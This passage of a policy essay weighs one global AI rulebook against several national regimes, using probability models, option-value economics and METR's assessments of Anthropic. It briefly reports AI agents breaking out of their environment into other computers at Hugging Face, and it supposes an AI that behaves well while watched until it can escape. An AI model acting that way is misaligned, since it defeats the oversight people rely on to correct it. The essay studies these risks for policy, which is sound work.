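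One withdrawn draft suggests that a government can respond to a rival's speed without checking whether the rival's rules are more lenient, though it does not prove that governments in general are racing to relax their rules. China requires a security assessment for many public AI services, and the United States has no equivalent. If pressure to keep up with rivals spreads, the world may keep as many regimes as before but lose most of the diversity that was supposed to make them useful.

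### Regulating use and regulating development

Koonin criticizes people for treating the regulation of AI's use and the regulation of its development as one project. A country can regulate how AI is used within its borders, in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis or policing, and many already do. But when it comes to development, meaning the research and large-scale training that produce more capable models, he writes that "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist". A government can still require its own developers to be open about their work, but that does not restrain developers elsewhere.

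The case for several regimes holds up well for rules on how AI is used. If Colorado has a bad rule on hiring software, the harm stays mostly in Colorado. The view that the most permissive regime determines everyone's fate is much stronger for rules on how AI is developed. Colorado can forbid its employers to use a particular model, but it cannot prevent a company in another country from training one that helps people make weapons.

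The distinction is a good first approximation, but it isn't clean. A fraudster in one country can use a model to deceive people in another, and Koonin himself includes AI-assisted design of biological weapons, which is a use, among the few matters he thinks need international agreement. Where the harm falls and whether anyone can undo it matter more than whether we call something a use.

Koonin and Scher's group agree that no country can restrain development alone, yet they draw opposite conclusions. Scher and colleagues conclude that every country must stop. Koonin concludes that global restraint is unworkable, for three reasons:

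- **Verification.** Enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can visit and satellites can see. Making a biological weapon leaves fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. Koonin thinks AI training leaves nothing comparable, because from outside it looks like any other work in a data centre.
- **Self-interest.** Countries tend to keep agreements when it is cheap to do so, and leading in AI brings military as well as economic power. Open societies would comply visibly, while closed ones could cheat.
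- **Benefits.** A country that gives up nuclear weapons gives up a means of mass destruction. One that gives up AI development also gives up better cancer diagnosis and faster drug discovery, and its citizens will eventually object.

He recommends instead that the United States require transparency from its own developers, invest in defences, stay at the frontier and seek narrow agreements on a few especially dangerous applications.

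Much of this disagreement is about chips. Koonin writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which governments can trace. Each is partly right, because adapting an existing model is cheap while training a new leading one is not. But according to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in three years a training run just under their limit would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 27 times as much computing. They therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms, though compliance would presumably be even harder to verify than with limits on chip use.

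If Koonin is right that nobody could enforce a single rulebook, the weakest-regime view could be true and still not justify one. But if every major power follows his advice and tries to stay at the frontier because the others will not stop, each has a reason to relax its rules. Koonin does not address this problem, which is the competitive pressure that Trager and colleagues feared.

### Where the argument can fail

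Very few countries have a developer capable of causing the worst failures. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table of recent models, nearly all the leading ones are American or Chinese. The "most permissive regime" may therefore be the more permissive of two, and a careless law in a country with no such developer endangers nobody abroad. The problem is more manageable if two governments could do much of the restraining. Scher and colleagues add that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

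This reply weakens as models spread. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If running last year's best model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the rules in almost every country matter, not just those in the two countries that train the best models.

Another reply is that people elsewhere can stop a failure before it does much damage. During OpenAI's breach, Hugging Face used the downloadable model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The attack came from a closed model's developer. AISI regards the months by which open models trail closed ones as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses using the best closed models.

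A country's strict rules for AI developers may do little against a failure abroad, but strict rules for the organizations it would affect can help. A country can make its hospitals secure their networks whatever other governments do. It can also make DNA suppliers screen their orders, though this protects people less if suppliers abroad don't screen theirs.

Defences work better against some harms than others. Scher and colleagues expect at least one technology for which attack is cheap and defence infeasible, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even defences that eventually work may come too late. The Firefox attacks worked because users had not yet received fixes that already existed. Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out in The Next Web's article that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Defences are therefore a good answer to the failures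 seen so far, but a much weaker one to a pathogen that has to be released only once.

The last reply is that a global rulebook does not solve the problem, even if all three premises are true. A single rulebook would set the risk in place of the most permissive national regime, so it makes the world safer only if it is stricter than the laxest national rule would have been. If it is too lax, it can also remove every stricter regime. That would be a loss, because the argument's conclusion is too strong. A strict rule in a country with half the world's leading developers cannot stop the other half, but it does reduce the number of places where a disaster could begin.

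There is little reason to trust negotiators to choose the right rule. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would regulate models by the computing used to train them. The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10^21 calculations in Miotti and Wasil's treaty to 10^25 in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24, would be regulated under the first threshold but not the second. Some researchers cited in the paper doubt that training compute is a good measure of danger at all. If they are right, all of these thresholds might measure the wrong thing.

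Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, so they suggest a low limit. A low limit is less likely to allow dangerous training but more likely to ban safe training, and the ban would apply worldwide. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year to revise their threshold, but this helps only if people survive the first mistake.

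Bostrom concedes that global governance could create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. His argument supports global powers only over problems that would devastate civilisation if states failed to agree, and he leaves open whether states should cooperate on anything else.

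## How does the number of regimes change the odds?

A mistake in one global rulebook would apply everywhere, but five national regimes give five chances for something to go wrong. A small probability model shows when each is the bigger problem. Its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured how often AI rules are too lax.

Suppose five regimes of equal size make up the world, and each writes a rule for the same dangerous technology. Each has a probability *p* = 0.1 of making its rule too lax (a false permission). Their errors are independent, so one regime's mistake doesn't change the chance that another will make it. The alternative is a single rulebook with the same 10% chance of being too lax. For simplicity, assume that a lax rule always leads to harm.

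The chances for the five regimes are then:

| Number of regimes that are too lax | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% |
| 1 | 32.8% |
| 2 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.81% |
| 4 | 0.045% |
| 5 | 0.001% |

### If the harm is contained

With a single rulebook, there is a 10% chance that everyone suffers and a 90% chance that nobody does. With five regimes, on average one regime in ten errs, so the expected share of the world that suffers is still 10%. The chance that everyone suffers falls from 10% to 0.1^5, or 0.001%, but the chance that someone suffers rises from 10% to 41%.

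*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) explains this with an investor who divides a fortune equally among several managers. If the investor picks them at random from the same pool and they work independently, hiring more of them makes the overall return less volatile without changing its average. Sah thinks political authority works similarly. A dictatorship may get a Lee Kuan Yew or an Idi Amin, while a country that spreads power among many people is less likely to get either extreme.

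Spreading the risk across five regimes does not alone reduce the average loss, so it gives no benefit to a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average outcome. Spreading is a reason to prefer five regimes only for someone who thinks losing the whole world at once is more than five times as bad as losing a fifth of it.

Failures are often more harmful when they happen everywhere at once. If one country's hospitals fail, its neighbours can send doctors and take in patients, but if every country's hospitals fail, nobody can help. Sah adds that an economy may drop sharply once its capital falls below some threshold, so one very bad ruler can do damage that lasts through many later ones. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, point out that a bank makes itself safer by diversifying, but if many banks diversify in the same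 way, they become more likely to fail together. The economic disruption tends to grow faster than the number of failures. Extinction is the extreme case because no one would be left to recover.

This isn't true of every harm. If a bad rule makes customer-service chatbots slightly worse, five countries with the rule probably suffer just five times as much harm in total as one.

### If one lax regime is enough

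Now suppose the harm crosses borders, and a single lax regime is enough to cause a global catastrophe. The world is safe only if all five regimes get their rules right. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 = 41%, compared with 10% under the single rulebook. (Adding the five 10% risks would give 50%, but that double-counts cases where two or more regimes err.) Diversity now raises both the average harm and the chance of the worst outcome, so even a very cautious planner has no reason to want it.

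The chance is 19% if only two regimes matter, which might be the case if only the United States and China have developers capable of causing the catastrophe.

To match the single rulebook's 10%, each of the five regimes would need an error rate of 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.1%, roughly a fifth of the world body's. Even a world body that was wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as each national regulator, would be the safer choice against this kind of hazard. Five regimes would do better only if the world body were wrong more than 41% of the time.

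These results depend heavily on how many lax regimes it takes to cause a catastrophe. If it takes two, the chance of catastrophe is 8.1%, slightly less than with one rulebook. If it takes three, the chance falls to 0.9%. Climate change is closer to the second case, and an engineered disease is closer to the first.

The odds also depend on whether the regimes' errors are independent. Suppose that half the time all five regimes rely on the same judgement and are right or wrong together. The chance of a global catastrophe from one lax regime is then the average of 10% and 41%, or about 25%. Shared errors therefore reduce the danger from cross-border harm. But they increase the danger from contained harm, because the chance that everyone suffers rises from 0.001% to 5%. In both cases, shared judgement brings the odds closer to those of a single rulebook. Finding out how alike today's regimes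 are would require evidence from outside the model.

### The break-even point

A government usually has to choose its approach before it knows what kind of hazard it will face. Let *g* be the probability that the hazard is one a single lax regime can turn into a global catastrophe. Otherwise the harm is contained. With five regimes, the chance of total loss is 0.41*g* + 0.00001(1 − *g*). With one rulebook it is 0.1 for either kind of hazard. Diversity lowers the chance of total loss when

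0.41*g* + 0.00001(1 − *g*) < 0.1,

which means when *g* is below about 24%. The contained hazards contribute almost nothing to the left side, so the threshold is roughly 0.1 divided by 0.41.

Shared errors don't change this threshold. When all five regimes rely on one judgement, they do exactly as well as a single rulebook, so the comparison depends only on the times when they judge separately. The threshold does depend on the number of regimes. It is 50% with two regimes, whatever the error rate, and about 20% with five regimes that rarely err.

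However, 24% is a generous figure for supporters of diversity because it counts only total loss and ignores the smaller losses that five regimes produce more often. Suppose a total loss is *W* times as bad as the sum of its parts, and the planner wants to minimise the expected damage:

| *W*: how much worse a total loss is than the sum of its parts | Five regimes are better if *g* is below |
|---|---|
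| No worse (*W* = 1) | Never better |
| Twice as bad | 14% |
| Ten times as bad | 23% |
| Incomparably worse | 24% |

If *W* is 1, five regimes can at best tie with one rulebook, and only if *g* is zero. Someone who thinks a worldwide failure is only twice as bad as its parts should prefer one rulebook if *g* is above 14%.

Much of the disagreement about regulatory diversity is probably about *g*. Howell and Zhang mostly discuss harms for which *g* is close to zero, while Scher and colleagues discuss superintelligence, for which they would put *g* close to one. These positions are compatible because they concern different hazards.

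### The opposite error

If each regime has a 30% chance of wrongly refusing a beneficial technology, a single global rulebook would deny it to the whole world 30% of the time. Five regimes that err independently would all refuse it only 0.24% of the time (0.3^5).

If the benefits stay where the technology is legal, an average of 30% of the world still goes without them. But benefits, like harms, can cross borders. If researchers in one country use AI to discover a drug, patients elsewhere can take it. One regime's permission is then enough to benefit everyone, just as it can be enough to harm everyone. Having several regimes therefore protects well against false refusals but poorly against false permissions whose harms cross borders.

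The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) proved a general version of this in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They compare two ways of choosing projects when everyone makes mistakes. In a "polyarchy", two firms judge projects independently, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other. In a "hierarchy", a second bureau reviews whatever the first accepts, so both must approve. If each judge accepts a given project with probability *a*, a polyarchy accepts it with probability *a*(2 − *a*) and a hierarchy with probability *a*². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2*a*(1 − *a*), unless the judges are certain to accept or certain to reject. A polyarchy therefore accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones.

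Whether the polyarchy or the hierarchy is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the error rates used above, each judge accepts 70% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. The polyarchy then accepts 91% of the good and 19% of the bad, while the hierarchy accepts 49% and 1%. If half of all projects are good, then by Sah and Stiglitz's formula the polyarchy is better unless a bad project loses more than about 2.3 times what a good one gains. The loss from a failed consumer gadget may be within that limit, but the loss from a pandemic is not.

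It would be a mistake to equate a global rulebook with their hierarchy. A rulebook is one judge, whereas a hierarchy is more like an arrangement in which every regime must consent. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, cover the cases in between with a committee that accepts a project if at least *k* of its *n* members do. Their formula also produces the earlier figures for hazards that need two or three lax regimes. For five regimes deciding whether the world gets a technology, it gives:

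| Approvals needed | Chance of allowing a dangerous technology | Chance of refusing a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.24% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 83% |
| One rulebook | 10% | 30% |

If the world required two or three approvals, it would make fewer errors of both kinds than under one rulebook. This advantage comes from combining several independent judgements, but national regimes mostly act separately. They therefore fall in the first row whenever one country's permission is enough to affect everyone.

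Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, proposes a vote of this kind for cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which is so cheap that one frightened state could do it alone. In Weitzman's model, a supermajority vote produces the best outcome for the world as a whole. Getting a state that loses the vote to obey it is harder than designing the vote.

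Sah and Stiglitz also give a reason to doubt that *p* would be the same in both arrangements. They show that a firm in a polyarchy will set a stricter standard than a bureau in a hierarchy, because nobody rechecks what the firm accepts and because it sees some projects that the other firm has already rejected. If regimes behaved like this, their error rate might fall below 10%. But each firm in their analysis bears the full loss from a bad project it accepts. A government that permits a dangerous AI model bears only part of the loss, so it has less reason to be strict.

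### The unilateralist's curse

The 41% could arise even if no government were reckless or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who each have the power to do something that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, and none has a general bias towards action. Each estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive.

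Whether a harmful action goes ahead depends on the most optimistic agent's opinion, even if the average opinion is quite accurate. If each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of thinking the action beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula that gave 41%. This chance approaches certainty as *N* grows. In one example, the action's true value is −1 and the typical error (the standard deviation) is 1, so each agent wrongly thinks the action beneficial about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is already about 50%.

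Their clearest historical case is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought in wild rabbits, but the country had hardly any until 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent should correct for this by estimating the action's value as if everyone else had decided against it, since the agent's own decision changes the outcome only in that case. In their example, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. For regulators, this would mean becoming stricter as the number of other regimes grows, which is another way to bring *p* down towards 2.1%.

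They also consider telling agents to obey existing laws. This works within a country. But they note that if people defer to national laws on an international matter, the curse reappears between nations, because the country with the most favorable view of the action is the most likely to allow it.

The result assumes that everyone wants the same thing, that the action has the same value whoever takes it, and that errors are independent. AI policy doesn't fit the first assumption well. A country that allows a risky model may gain money and military power from it while the rest of the world shares the danger. That probably makes the problem worse, because a government could then allow the model even after estimating the risk correctly.

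The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. A single AI rulebook has the same problem if adopting it requires unanimous consent, because the most pessimistic government can block it. If amendments also require unanimous consent, one government can keep everyone under a rule that the rest know to be wrong.

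The main objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that history would have gone better if everyone had followed their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably would have disapproved. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that successful acts of defiance may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra rashness helped.

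The objection is a good one for actions whose harm people can survive and correct. It is weaker for irreversible global failures, because nobody would be left to add them to the historical record.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is how governments react to each other. It assumes that one regime's strictness never makes another more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower that are both developing powerful AI. A limit on risk slows the leader's development and moves the computing power this frees into safety work. If we ignore the follower, the limit reduces the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But if the follower keeps racing, in one version of the paper's model the limit raises the global probability from 80% to 97%, and the part that comes from the follower grows from 13% to 47%.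 These numbers depend on assumptions as much as the ones above do, but they show that a strict regime could leave the world at greater risk than we would estimate by treating each regime separately.

Governments might also become more careful together. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each state chooses whether to race or pause in response to its rival. A state that is well ahead and sufficiently afraid of catastrophe pauses out of self-interest. When the two are nearly level, both may race even though they expect catastrophe, because each fears the other winning even more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, finding that a higher risk of existential catastrophe does not stop the race. Whether regimes react by relaxing or tightening their rules could easily matter more than how many regimes there are.

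Regulators may also rely on each other too much. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a facility can make it less secure, because the guards may share a weakness, leave the work to one another, or feel so safe that they take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. A national regulator might similarly skip a test because it assumes another country's regulator has done it.

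A lax rule doesn't always lead to harm, either. If only one in ten lax rules ends in catastrophe, the risk from a hazard that one regime can turn global falls to 4.9% with five regimes and 1% with one rulebook. The comparison is then worse for diversity, because five regimes carry nearly five times the risk of one rulebook, up from about four times.

Finally, the model covers only one hazard and one decision. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, and that each could occur at different stages, including long after AI matches human abilities. If the world faces three separate hazards that one lax regime can turn global, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 27% with one rulebook and 79% with five regimes. These figures hold only if error rates stay constant. Regulators who survive the first hazard may learn from it, and several regimes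 may learn faster than one.

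## What can regulators still learn if a mistake cannot be undone?

If Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT was a mistake, neighbouring countries could see it and the Italian authority could correct it within weeks. Comparing regimes works well when mistakes are this visible and quick to correct.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue in The Regulatory Review that governments have more than one chance to regulate AI because they can change their rules. They can, but that keeps people safe only if no failure under the present rule is so bad that a better rule comes too late, and if governments can write the better rule before such a failure happens.

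Governments can also revise a rule without having learned from it. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act, parts of which had not yet taken effect. A government can evidently reopen even a very large statute quickly, but nobody had had time to learn much from how the Act worked. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser note that commentators saw American pressure behind the decision.

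### What it costs to give up a choice

In 1974 economists worked out how much is lost by making an irreversible decision when better information is on its way. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a planner who can either develop a tract of land or preserve it. Claude Henry studied a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners in such cases tended to replace uncertain future benefits with their averages and pick the option with the highest total. Henry proved in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) that this method leads to too many irreversible decisions, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

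Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having used the averages himself, and restates the 1974 model in two periods. In the first period the planner develops the land (1) or leaves it alone (0), and development is permanent. At the start of the second period the planner learns θ, the fact that settles which use of the land is better. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the net benefits in each period and E stands for an average over the possible values of θ, the two choices are worth:

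- develop now: *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)]
- wait: *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}]

A planner who forgets that θ will be known before the second choice values waiting at only *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}. This is never higher than the correct value, because choosing after learning θ is at least as good as choosing before. The difference is the option value of waiting.

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a developer publish the weights of a new model. There is a 90% chance that the model is safe, in which case publication is worth $10 billion a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publication is still worth $10 billion in the first year, but in the second year someone uses the model as a weapon and causes a loss of $150 billion. Tests will show which kind of model it is by the start of the second year.

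| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6 | 4 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then publish only if the model is safe | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |

On present information, publishing has the higher expected payoff, 4 against 0, even after counting the expected damage. An analyst who expected to learn nothing more would recommend it. But waiting is worth 9, because the tests let the government avoid the loss of 150. The government should wait, because publishing now gives up that option and would have to be worth more than 9 to be the better choice.

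The answer changes if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can switch it off at the end of the first year. Launching at once is then worth 19 (10 in the first year and an average of 9 in the second), and waiting is still worth 9. When a decision is reversible, trying something is usually the better way to learn about it, and most supporters of regulatory diversity have reversible decisions in mind.

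Waiting helps only if the government learns something in the meantime, a condition the OECD also attaches to option value. In the example, suppose the tests never flag a safe model as dangerous but miss some dangerous ones. Waiting then beats publishing only if the tests catch more than two thirds of the dangerous models. With worse tests, the government learns too little to justify the delay.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information arrives whether or not the planner goes ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption is often doubtful for AI. Researchers can test a model in private, but some of its uses and weaknesses become known only after millions of people have tried it.

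If the harm is contained within one country, having several regimes solves this problem, because a country that waits can learn from one that goes ahead. With the figures above, a country gets 9 by waiting for its neighbour's results and 4 by going first, so every country has a reason to let another go first. But if the published weights can hurt people anywhere, one country's decision to publish them takes away every other country's option to avoid the loss by waiting. A country that waited has forgone whatever it would have earned in the first year and is still exposed.

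So option value gives each government a reason to be careful, but when harm crosses borders, governments can keep the option open only by acting together. A single rulebook could keep it open for all of them, but it could also allow publication and close it for everyone in one decision.

### Losses from waiting

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) applies this reasoning to regulation. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay for an "option" to prevent it later. But he recognises that precautions can have irreversible costs too. If a country rebuilds its power stations to cut emissions and climate change turns out to be mild, it can't get the money back.

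In the example, keeping the option open means giving up the first year's benefit of 10. If that benefit were more than 15, the government should publish at once. The benefit may include lives, and if people die while regulators hold back a model that would have helped find a treatment, those deaths cannot be undone either. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who would have lived longer if regulation had not made nuclear energy so expensive. They add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so delaying it could itself lead to a catastrophe.

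These losses belong in the calculation, but most of them, unlike extinction, leave future benefits within reach. A government that waits a year loses that year's benefits but can still have the later ones. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and many cases fall between a short delay and extinction. For example, a ten-year ban may leave a country without the engineers and companies it would need to start again.

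People can accept the theory and still disagree about which step is irreversible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, think it is unregulated development. They argue that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction, because scientific uncertainty does not excuse a delay that may have irreversible consequences. Winter and Bullock worry more about early regulation, since rules are "stickier" than people expect. For now they want governments to avoid strict rules and to spend almost without limit on expertise, testing and legal powers they could use later.

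Both are partly right. A bad statute can last for decades, but legislators can repeal it. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to regulate home taping. The personal computer made this poor law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, and the country recovered from it. Holding off on strict rules is the riskier way to keep options open if the worst fears about AI are justified, but Winter and Bullock's approach avoids a lot of needless damage if those fears are exaggerated.

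### Could a world authority become permanent?

An international rulebook is harder to repeal than a statute. Cihon, Maas and Kemp worry that a body could survive without working, and that worry applies here. A very effective world authority that became tyrannical would be much worse.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that a totalitarian world government could last longer than past totalitarian regimes. Those regimes have not lasted long so far. Germany lost a war, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China became much freer after Mao. Caplan asks whether this was luck. In excerpts he published on Econlib in 2005, he says such a regime lasts only if each leader's successor is equally committed. A regime with freer rivals will fall behind unless it lets its future leaders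 see how people in those countries live, which may weaken the leaders' commitment. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant without falling behind.

In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he calls this a guess. Most relevant to AI is his warning that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason to create such a government. *Singleton*, a forum essay about one-world government, shares the concern but is less pessimistic. It suggests that world government would make most catastrophic risks easier to manage, and that dictatorships have tended to be unstable. But it notes that historians have no good example of a large, isolated, recent democracy from which to judge what would happen without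 competing regimes as "rivals or safety valves".

An agreement about AI would be much narrower than a world government. A body that inspects data centres has no army, collects no taxes and doesn't choose any country's leaders. Member countries keep their own elections, courts and newspapers. People can still move from one country to another, so the Cato Institute's objection that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government doesn't apply. Caplan's mechanism depends on the absence of outside influences, and a treaty on training runs would leave nearly all of those influences in place.

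This is a good reply to Caplan as long as the agreement stays narrow. It is weaker for Bostrom's version, in which the authority can watch almost everyone. It is weaker still if governments agree to build the most powerful AI together rather than not to build it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could get so far ahead of everyone else that it would in effect become a world government. Forethought presents this as work in progress and can't say how likely it is.

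If Forethought is right, refusing to sign a treaty offers no protection, because one country could still reach the same position by winning a race. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to a single government, because the other members could resist one that turned authoritarian. It also wants the arrangement to be explicitly temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after some years, following the example of the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat. That commitment would help only if the members could still insist on it when the time came.

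### Learning from near misses

If nobody can correct a failure afterwards, regulators have to learn about it beforehand from smaller failures. The best example so far is probably the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in the summer of 2026. The victims could repair most of what the agents did, but an AI system that permanently escaped human control would probably also have to get out of its environment and into other people's computers, as these agents did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

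Governments can react to a near miss within months, as the American government did with the White House accord of September 2026, though the accord contains only voluntary promises.

A near miss is most informative when it has the same cause as the disaster and differs mainly in scale. Someone outside the company also has to hear about it, and a report to California's Office of Emergency Services helps a regulator in Brussels only if someone passes it on.

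People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. After several space shuttle flights in the early 1980s, engineers found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. This was a warning, but each flight had returned safely, which looked like evidence that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. NASA came to treat it as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed completely, destroying *Challenger* and killing its crew of seven.

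Some failures give no warning of this kind. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, it would not have burned a small part first and then stopped. Someone who plans to release an engineered disease has good reason to avoid a visible rehearsal. An AI system that wanted to escape and knew people were watching might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. In all three cases the record would look clean until the disaster, so a long run without incidents gives a regulator little evidence of safety.

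Regulators can still look for signs of danger in the technology itself, without waiting for an accident. Developers do this by setting thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed one. METR had access to private data and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

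Other regulators may never see the evidence behind such a judgement. In a companion report on the pace of research at Anthropic, METR writes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, but secrecy also limits what governments can learn from one another, and the case for comparing regimes depends on that learning.

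Having several different regimes may still help, because they can compare how well their tests find danger before a catastrophe, even though they can't compare how their rules perform in one. If Europe's evaluators found a way out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment) that American auditors had missed, both could improve their tests before anyone was hurt. The regimes would have to use different tests and share the results.

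### How much time is there?

That companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best public evidence on how fast the leading models are improving. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and estimated that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. That is roughly two years of earlier progress in one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

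The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included. It applies to well-specified tasks, and messier work may be improving more slowly. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

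The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much more. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI progress a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast and METR's assessment are not fully independent reasons to expect rapid progress.

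Lawmaking is slower, though how much slower depends on who has to agree:

| Rule | Period measured | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal (April 2021) to entry into force (August 2024) | 3 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal (April 2021) to enforcement powers (August 2026) | 5 years 3 months |
| California | Veto of SB 1047, an earlier safety bill (September 2024), to SB 53 taking effect (January 2026) | 1 year 3 months |
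| New York's RAISE Act | Signature (December 2025) to taking effect (January 2027) | About 1 year |
| China's Interim Measures | Public draft (April 2023) to taking effect (August 2023) | 4 months |

At the pace METR estimates, AI would now advance as much in the time the EU took to bring its AI Act into force as it did in about six years at the earlier pace (3.6 to 9.5 years across METR's range). A law proposed in December 2026 on the same schedule would enter into force in March 2030. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, the law's drafters would be writing for models far less capable than the ones it would eventually govern. The AI Act already had this problem, since ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission proposed the Act.

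Revising a law can be quicker than passing the first one, because the institutions already exist. Governments can also act quickly without a new law, as Italy did against ChatGPT. But quick action has mostly come from one authority acting within its own country or from voluntary promises. National regimes are better able than an international rulebook to respond to a warning in time, because fewer governments have to agree. If the harm crosses borders, though, a quick response in one country may protect nobody.

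Because time is short, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments prepare before the evidence is clear. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers take years, so they expect governments that start only once the danger is unmistakable to miss the best moment to act. This is sound advice even for someone who wants stricter rules now. But a government with the power to stop a dangerous project still has to decide when to use it, and the evidence may remain unclear. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could say only that it was "plausible" that the models had crossed a warning threshold.

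## Are today's AI regimes different enough to make different mistakes?

Having several regimes protects against error only if they don't all make the same mistake. Counting laws is a poor way to check this, because two legislatures that adopt the same clause are relying on the same judgement. Even people who work independently can make the same mistake, as computer scientists found when they tried to make software safer by having several versions written separately.

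### Separate teams, same mistakes

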